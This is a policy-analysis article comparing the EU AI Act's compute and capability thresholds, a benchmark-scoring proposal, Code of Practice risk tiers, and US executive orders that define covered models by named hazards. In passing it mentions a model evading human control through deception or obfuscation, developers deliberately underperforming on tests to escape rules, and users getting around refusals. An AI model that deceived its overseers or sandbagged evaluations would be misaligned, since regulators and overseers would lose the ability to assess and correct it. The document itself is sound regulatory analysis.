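# Named dangerous capabilities as triggers for AI rules: US law, developer frameworks and the EU test

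## How a rule decides which AI models it covers

Laws on artificial intelligence often place extra duties on companies that build very powerful models, so they need a test to identify that small group of models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its extra duties to models whose overall ability is about as high as that of the best in existence. Several American rules and AI developers' own safety policies instead refer to particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or an AI system escaping human control.

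A badly drawn test can leave companies unable to tell whether a rule applies to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that these companies may comply when they don't need to, or break the rule without meaning to. The result is weaker protection for the public and more litigation.

The models at issue are general-purpose models, which learn from an enormous body of text, images or other data and can then draft a contract, fix a program or explain a chemistry paper. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. Most older AI programs did one job, such as reading number plates or recommending films. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other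 companies build these models into products that the original developer never planned, so regulating them by intended use is awkward. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, sorted AI by risk, and the member states and the European Parliament later added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the resulting law treats AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

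### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that shape its output, until its predictions fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares measuring training compute to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus.

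The total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold in the EU Act. Besides the main training run, the EU counts other work that raises a model's abilities before release, such as producing synthetic training data and fine-tuning, according to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles in the European Commission's published text of the Act.

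Training compute does not measure what a model can do, and the case for using it is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with both capability and risk and regulators can quantify it. Developers also have to reserve computing power before a large training run begins, so they know early whether they will cross a threshold. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, so a purely capability-based definition is poorly suited to governing development, though it can still govern release.

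The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with several layers of proxy tend to stop matching their purpose. For example, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models it should cover. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raises a related worry that frontier rules assume better models come from bigger training runs, while companies have been turning to methods that make a model "reason" for longer when someone uses it. That later computation is not training compute.

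The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but the most suitable approach for now. They ordinarily treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that took 10^24 operations and can only transcribe speech does not count, and a model below the threshold does count if it shows real breadth. Even at this first step, then, the legal test is what the model can do, and the compute threshold is a convenient way to estimate that.

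### From capability to classification in the EU Act

A general-purpose model can fall into a stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", by way of two definitions and a classification rule.

Article 3(64) defines *high-impact capabilities* as those that equal or surpass the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition compares a model with the best models available, without listing skills or setting a score. Because the best models keep improving, the Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the bar to move over time. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed bar instead. It covered future models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations *in 2024*, so the bar would have stayed at the 2024 level as models improved.

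Article 3(65) defines *systemic risk*. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products and companies that build on the model. The Act starts from a model's capabilities rather than from a particular risk, on the premise in Recital 111 that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

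*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, places a model in the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent in capability or impact. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. If the provider, which is the Act's word for the company that puts the model on the market, disagrees, it has to argue against the presumption. A model below the threshold can still fall into the stricter class under Article 51(1).

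The EU's written rule can be called a *general parity test*, which covers a model if its overall capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In practice, the EU has mostly relied on a compute threshold. The Commission can add benchmarks through secondary legislation. Until it does, according to its 2025 guidelines, a provider must notify it only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider makes a large enough modification to a model already covered.

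This matters more because the threshold has not kept pace with the most advanced models. By June 2025 at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Sexton cites, while only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens more would cross the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. If the threshold stays the same while the most advanced models improve, the presumption will cover more models that no longer match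 them, and so will fit the definition it is meant to support less well.

The consequences of classification are substantial. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source releases. For the stricter class, the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties:

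- notifying the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it;
- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks;
- reporting serious incidents;
- protecting the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

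### Three places where a named danger can enter

Article 3(64) does not name any danger. Article 3(65) comes closer by referring to public health and public security, but it does not specify which abilities threaten these legally protected interests.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model only on viral genomes, and it becomes very good at designing pathogens and useless at everything else. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that can only simulate weather or physical systems as too narrow to be general-purpose, and by the same reasoning Article 51 would probably not cover this one. It would cover a leading chatbot, even if the developer had carefully removed all knowledge of virology. The legal text permits this result, though whether real models ever differ this sharply is an empirical question.

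The alternative is a *hazard-specific trigger*, which depends on whether a model can do, or help someone do, a named dangerous thing. Such a trigger can serve three purposes in a rule, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion.

A dangerous capability can serve as a *coverage trigger*, the condition that brings a model or developer under the rule, as in a law that applied only to models able to help a novice make a nerve agent. It can also be a *duty trigger*, which adds an obligation for a model or developer already covered. For example, a company might have to guard a model against theft by foreign intelligence services once the model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Or it can be an *intervention trigger*, the condition that lets a government restrict or block a model. The consequences of a mistake differ greatly among the three. A false alarm may mean only some unnecessary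 paperwork under a coverage trigger, but it can keep a useful product off the market under an intervention trigger.

The EU scheme names specific dangers, but only for models already in the stricter class. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights. These dangers define what providers must address, but they do not quite trigger the duty. A provider has to look into loss of control whether or not its model shows any sign of it, whereas a true trigger would add a further duty once that sign appeared.

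A rule can use different kinds of test at different stages. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends using compute only to select which models to evaluate, then using tests for dangerous capabilities to inform the rules on deployment. A rule can also cover companies rather than models. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the large companies at the frontier, much as American law regulates banks and insurers.

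A rule can select models by compute and training data and still be aimed at biological weapons. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on certain models. Until officials wrote a fuller technical definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the code of DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers did not have to find out whether their models could design a pathogen, but the lower threshold makes little sense except as a precaution against misuse of biology.

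### Four tests of a good definition

A rule could use compute, parity with the frontier or named hazards to decide which AI models it covers, and common standards help in comparing these options. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) propose four such standards in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments that the Institute for Law & AI published as the authors' own views.

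*Risk-tracking* is how closely the definition follows the risk the policy is meant to manage. Arnold and Bernardo judge that compute correlates strongly with advanced capability, except in some specialised models, but that it tracks risk less closely than a direct measure of capability would.

*Resilience to circumvention* is how hard the definition is to evade. Training compute is fairly resilient, since a developer that cuts it to escape a rule will usually end up with a worse model. It works less well for models that rely heavily on computation at the time of use, and for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets similar performance with far less compute.

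*Clarity* is whether a company can predict that the rule will apply to it, and it is the criterion on which compute thresholds do best. Models often differ in training compute by a factor of ten or more, so most developers know which side of the threshold they are on without legal advice.

*Flexibility* is whether a definition stays accurate as technology changes, and definitions based on compute are the least flexible. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a precedent in American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

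Arnold and Bernardo prefer to pair compute, as an initial filter, with evaluations of capability. The EU test is also a kind of pairing, and the four standards help show the tradeoff it makes. Article 3(64) is about as flexible as a definition can be, since it moves with the frontier, but a company somewhat behind the leaders would struggle to say whether it meets the definition. The 10^25 presumption is clearer but goes out of date. A hazard-specific trigger ought to track risk best, because it names the harm that lawmakers worry about. Its clarity depends on whether anyone can measure the dangerous ability well enough for a company to know that its model has it.

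## The case for judging models by general capability

A hazard-specific trigger only works for dangers that lawmakers have thought of and that someone knows how to measure. Defenders of the EU's approach doubt that anyone has a complete list of dangers, or reliable tests for everything on it, so they favor finding the most capable models first and then looking for dangers in them.

Recital 111 is the official version of this reasoning, since its premise is that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities. According to the European Commission's published text, people may better understand all that a model can do once it is on the market or other companies are working with it. A company that connects a model to a web browser and a program that runs code may find abilities the developer never looked for. If the duty to look for dangers began only after someone had demonstrated one,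 it would often begin too late.

The recital therefore calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". A decent test of general ability will predict breadth and skill almost by definition. Whether it also predicts risk depends on how closely dangerous abilities rise with general ones, and much of the EU's case depends on that link being close.

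### Unlisted dangers and the burden of proof

Suppose a law covered only models that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a new model was very good at running thousands of fake investors to move share prices. The developer would have no duties under that law until the legislature amended the list. Under Article 51, if the model was at the frontier, the developer would already have had to assess systemic risks, and it would have to report serious incidents. The developer might still miss the problem, but it would have a team looking for such risks, and the regulator could already demand documents.

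The general test also avoids a circular problem. If a dangerous capability is the coverage trigger, someone has to show that a model has it before any duties apply. But the developer has the model and most of the evidence, and careful testing is one of the duties that would apply only once the trigger is met. So the company that tests least has the best chance of staying outside the law. Heim and Koessler avoid this problem in their defence of compute thresholds by using the threshold only to identify models that deserve further scrutiny.

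In practice, this lets the regulator start early. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, and the office did not first have to establish that any model was dangerous.

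### Turning benchmark scores into one measure

Article 3(64) compares a model with "the most advanced" models, but one model may be best at mathematics and another at programming. To apply the definition without relying on compute, a regulator needs a way to combine many skills into one ranking.

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published a proposal for doing this in October 2025. The study is by outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a known way of scoring the answers. They suggest six:

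- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes;
- the most difficult level of MATH, a test of mathematical reasoning;
- HumanEval, short programming problems;
- subsets of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks.

The benchmarks should be as diverse as possible, since a set of mathematics tests would only measure mathematics. They should also be public, widely accepted, and quick and cheap to run (as a rough guide, under $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time). They must still distinguish between the best models, so if the top three all score within one percentage point of the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and must be removed.

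The next step is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many related measurements with a few numbers. The method treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The direction in which the cloud is longest is called the first principal component, and a model's position along it is its capability score.

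Before doing this, the analyst puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. For a model with result *x* on a benchmark with average *m* and spread *s*, the calculation is:

score = sum over all benchmarks of *w* × (*x* − *m*) / *s*

The weights *w* come from the direction of the cloud. The regulator then chooses a reference model on the border of the most advanced group and uses that model's score as the cut-off.

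### An invented example

Here are four imaginary models and their results, in per cent, on three imaginary benchmarks. The last column is the score the method produces.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 70 | 1.83 |
| B | 75 | 40 | 90 | 0.77 |
| C | 65 | 60 | 50 | −0.29 |
| D | 55 | 20 | 30 | −2.32 |

The averages are 70 in knowledge, 50 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and the standard deviations are 11.2, 22.4 and 22.4. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents mathematics and programming from dominating the result just because the models differ more on them. Model A is 1.342 standard deviations above average in knowledge and mathematics, and 0.447 above in programming.

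Knowledge scores correlate at 0.8 with scores on each of the other two benchmarks, while mathematics and programming scores correlate at only 0.4 with each other. Knowledge therefore best predicts the other two, and the method gives it a weight of 0.643, against 0.542 for each of the others. Model A's score is 0.643 × 1.342 + 0.542 × 1.342 + 0.542 × 0.447 = 1.83, where zero is the average of the four models. A single score per model captures about 78% of the variation in the table.

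The calculation does not determine which model the regulator should use as the reference. If the regulator chooses B, the cut-off is 0.77, and A and B count as having high-impact capabilities. C does not, though it beats B by 20 points in mathematics. If the regulator chooses A, B does not qualify either, despite being the best of the four at programming.

### How well the method works on real models

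Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four of their benchmarks on 33 models. Their formula takes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies MMLU-Pro by 2.60, GPQA-diamond by 3.27, the hardest level of MATH by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then adds these together and subtracts 5.25.

As an illustration, the study used the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.99, as the cut-off. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o itself. A company could put a new model's benchmark results into the formula to see whether it reached the cut-off. After adjustment for scale, the four benchmarks had almost equal weights, so a plain average would have worked nearly as well. The study also offers a plain-average version for regulators who want something easier to explain.

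The first component accounted for 69% of the variation among the models, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. General ability is therefore a real pattern in the data, but a single score for it leaves out nearly a third of the variation, which could easily include an unusual skill at one kind of task.

The ranking was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues dropped any one benchmark, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. When they dropped two, it was still 0.80 to 0.88. They judge this robust enough for practical purposes. That seems right for sorting the field as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a company whose model scores near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 on a scale that ran from about −4 to 3 and missed the cut-off by 0.05, so a slightly different test set-up could have put it on the other side.

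Measurement errors can be much larger than that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. The study describes this as a known failure in a proof of concept and says a real version would need far more rigour, but a regulator who trusted the figure would have exempted the model from the rules.

To keep costs down, the study proposes testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, and only models that also do well enough on GPQA-diamond and MATH go on to the expensive agent tasks. The percentages are illustrative. The regulator would revise the benchmarks, cut-off and instructions every six months as the leading models improve. Revisions are needed because benchmarks can stop separating these models. According to the study, this may have happened to HumanEval by May 2025, months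 before the study was published.

A company might also underperform on purpose to escape the rules. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, and would use the regulator's result if it was much better than the company's with the same method. They also point out that a low score makes a product look bad to customers. I think this advantage of the general test is underrated, since companies like to advertise how capable their models are but have no such reason to advertise how dangerous they are.

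### Where named dangers enter EU practice

The EU does name dangers, but only after it has classified a model. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, by the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, explains that the chapter concerns only the duties for models with systemic risk.

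Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious people to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
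- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The list is a minimum, and the Code also requires signatories to look for dangers that are not on it. Under Measure 2.1, they must draw up a wider list of possible systemic risks, considering matters such as major accidents, privacy and concentration of power. Their tests must include open-ended exploration to find unexpected behaviour. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific evidence is too limited for a complete assessment.

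For each risk they identify, signatories then set *risk tiers*, levels of danger defined mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Signatories can use another standard for a risk that does not suit tiers, but not for the four named risks. They must describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far.

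A developer might, for example, define its lower cyber tier as the ability to help a beginner use known attack tools, and its higher tier as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. Even if a new model reaches only the lower tier, the developer needs a safety margin, because the tests may not have brought out the model's full ability, the model may improve later, or users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment.

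Risk tiers are therefore close to a hazard-specific trigger for duties, since reaching a named level of danger brings additional safeguards. The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, as judged by benchmark scores and the absence of any new risk scenario.

The weak point is that companies write their own tiers. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared developers' 2025 safety frameworks with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. It found that the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mostly qualitative, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's did not clearly map to specific tests. xAI did set numbers, such as having its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, but had not tied them to any specific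 harm scenario.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that the AI Office will struggle to compare biological risk assessments because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) adds that companies decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. I think both criticisms are fair, but they concern how the EU handles dangers after it classifies a model, so they don't show that it should have classified models differently.

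### General skill is not itself a harm

A more basic objection is that the EU test measures the wrong thing, since skill at mathematics, for example, is not harmful in itself. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. The objection is notable coming from Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the scoring proposal. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks the Code covers.

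Suppose model C in the invented example, which falls below the cut-off, were better than A and B at explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. No column in the table would measure that skill. Adding a virology benchmark might not help much, because principal component analysis captures what the benchmarks have in common, and C's virology score would depart from that pattern.

Defenders can answer that general skill contributes to many harms, though it is not itself a harm. The Code lists 14 kinds of capability as possible sources of systemic risk, and several are ordinary, such as learning new tasks, planning over long periods and using tools. A person trying to build a weapon needs help with planning and troubleshooting as well as with the obviously dangerous steps.

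They can also answer that the general test only determines which models to examine. Vanschoren's own proposal works roughly this way. All general-purpose models would first go through a cheap capability screen, and those above the threshold would go on to expensive tests for particular dangers. The proposal makes exceptions for models below the threshold that raise red flags for manipulation or loss of control in the first round, or that are intended for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. Vanschoren would also let harmful tendencies count towards classification alongside general capability. But while tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, so it would be hard to rely on tests for particular dangers alone.

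I find this reply convincing for harmless models that the EU covers by mistake. Their developers have to do some testing and paperwork, a real but bearable burden, and the tests should show that there is little to worry about. The reply is much weaker for dangerous models that the EU misses, because a model that the first screen doesn't catch never reaches the tests that would have exposed it. The Commission can still designate such a model based on factors like its autonomy, tools and number of users. But somebody has to notice the model first, and the Act's definition of systemic risk is also an obstacle, since it only includes risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

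## US executive orders that define models by what they could help destroy

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, defined its central category, the *dual-use foundation model*, by how well a model performed at tasks that threaten security or health. A model some way behind the frontier could therefore qualify in principle. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which also identifies models by a hazard but uses a classified threshold.

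### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), has two parts, one about the kind of model and one about what it can do.

The first half of the definition covers size and generality. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of the data instead of copying human-written labels. It also needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to be usable in a wide range of contexts. These conditions excluded specialised programs, much as the EU's requirement of generality does. The imaginary model trained only on viral genomes, which Article 51 would probably miss, would probably have fallen outside this definition too, since viral genomes are hardly broad data. The minimum size was also bound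 to become outdated, because it excluded a distilled model with eight billion parameters, whatever that model could do.

The second half of the definition contains the hazard-specific trigger. It covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The words about modification matter because people can extend a model's abilities after release by training it further on a few thousand examples or connecting it to other software. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so people unknown to the developer can make these changes. But the order gives no measure of "easily", which could mean an afternoon's work for a student or a month's work for a skilled team. It also sets no score or point of comparison for "high levels of performance".

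Three examples follow, and each describes a different sort of danger.

The first example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. This tests *uplift*, meaning how much more able a person is to cause harm with the model than without it. To measure this, a tester needs to know how far a novice would get with a search engine and a library. A model useful only to trained virologists would not fit this example, although it might still fall under the general wording before it.

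The cyber example covers powerful offensive operations in which a model automatically finds and exploits software flaws across a wide range of possible targets. The criterion is what the model can do, whether or not the user is a novice, so a tester can run the model on practice systems and count how many it breaks into. This is easier to measure than uplift, which may be one reason why cyber capability became the basis of the later order.

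In the last example, the model permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. A model that hid what it was doing from its supervisors would qualify even if nobody involved meant harm.

Section 3(k) introduces its examples with "such as", so the list is open. This partly addresses a worry among defenders of the EU's approach that a list of named dangers leaves out whatever lawmakers failed to imagine. No list names a model that runs thousands of fake investors to move share prices, but such a model could well pose a serious risk to "national economic security". This breadth makes the definition less clear, because a company cannot test its model against every task that might threaten the economy.

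Under the final provision of section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if the developer has added technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about nerve agents still counts if it has the knowledge to answer them. This makes sense for a rule concerned with what could go wrong, since users find ways around refusals, and a thief who steals the parameters can remove the safeguards. The provision also prevents developers from avoiding the definition by adding safeguards, though they could still avoid it by making sure that a model never acquires the ability, for example by removing virology from the training data, provided nobody could easily add the ability later.

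### Why the reporting duty ran on compute

The definition was a coverage trigger, and the main duty attached to it was reporting. Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or that showed an intent to do so. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report:

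- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing.

Section 4.2(b) directed the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the two compute thresholds already described applied, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company therefore did not have to decide for itself whether its next model might help a novice build a weapon.

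The order does not give a reason for falling back on compute, but its timetable suggests one. The reporting requirement was due in 90 days, while guidance on how to red-team these models was due in 270 days from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. For about six months, companies would have to report on dangerous models without an official way to tell which models were dangerous. The duty also covered models that companies were only planning, for which a developer could estimate compute but not test abilities.

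The definition and the interim reporting rule could cover very different models. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the general threshold of 10^26. If that model could guide a novice through making a weapon, it would meet every clause of section 3(k), but its developer would have had nothing to report under the interim rule. The full reporting requirements would still have applied to a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The interim rule reached very few companies, since even in mid-2025 only a handful of models had probably passed 10^26, on the Epoch AI figures that Sexton cites.

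The lower threshold for biology, by contrast, covered models that the definition would often exclude. Section 4.2(b) applied to "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein, using more than 10^23 operations, but such a model would often fail the definition's requirements for broad data and a wide range of contexts. The drafters evidently cared more about catching a dangerous biological model than about keeping the two provisions consistent. In this one case, compute and data type were a better guide to the hazard than the hazard-based definition.

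Section 4.2 also required companies to report any computing cluster, a group of linked machines in one data centre, with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. From these reports, the government would know who was able to train a reportable model before any training began.

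A separate provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies also fell back on compute. It covered large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", which again defined them by a hazard. Until officials defined those capabilities in technical terms, the test was 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

Until NIST's guidance was ready, Biden's order required developers to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. In practice, the order resembled the EU scheme more than its definition suggests, because coverage depended on compute and a list of hazards shaped what developers had to report. The EU also requires providers of covered models to carry out evaluations and mitigate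 risks, whereas Biden's order required only information, including the results of any tests the company had chosen to run.

### What was left after January 2025

A year after the order, Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 assigned testing to government agencies. It directed NIST's AI Safety Institute to seek developers' voluntary cooperation in testing at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover whether the models could help with offensive cyber operations or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own. The memorandum also directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified testing for cyber threats.

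Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revocation ended the federal definition and the reporting duty that depended on it, but some cooperation continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

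The institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), continued to review models and publish some of the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the 2026 order.

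### A classified threshold for cyber capability

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two months after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic credited the model with finding thousands of vulnerabilities.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* creates a category called the *covered frontier model*. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model belongs in the category. The order contains no list of dangers and no compute figure. The definition leaves out evasion of human control and biological weapons, which came first in Biden's list, so a model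 that is very good at helping novices grow viruses could still fall outside the category. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a broader shift from AI safety, meaning how models behave, to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

The Director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. It is slightly unclear whether "determination" refers to the threshold, the classification of individual models, or both. The most natural reading is that the NSA makes the final decision on both, since no other agency is assigned to classify individual models.

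The steps that follow designation are voluntary. The agencies had to design a framework that let a developer ask the government whether an unfinished model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days and then help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait much longer. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft had provided for up to 90 days.

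Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order has a hazard-specific coverage trigger but attaches no duty to it.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after signing the order, the administration acted without relying on it when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Export controls let a government restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how to foreign countries and people. The general concern was that attackers could use such models to find weaknesses in other people's software. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The department withdrew its letter on 30 June.

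The episode lasted 18 days and ended before 1 August, when the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 was due. The government had therefore intervened against a named danger before deciding how much of that danger was too much. Anthropic could not have looked up the level of ability that would prompt such a letter, and a competitor with a similar model could not tell whether it would get one too. Mistakes do the most harm with an intervention trigger, and in this case the public had no trigger to examine.

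The letter also shows how limited section 3(c) is. The clause provides only that nothing *in that section* authorises compulsory licensing. It does not affect any powers the government has under other laws, including export controls, so the order does not guarantee that a company won't be stopped. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider such measures alongside the order, including their effect on companies' willingness to comply.

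### A framework for participants only

As the deadline approached, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what was still unknown, including how a review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether taking part was really voluntary. Those questions remained open after an official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", because the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Axios, 2026).

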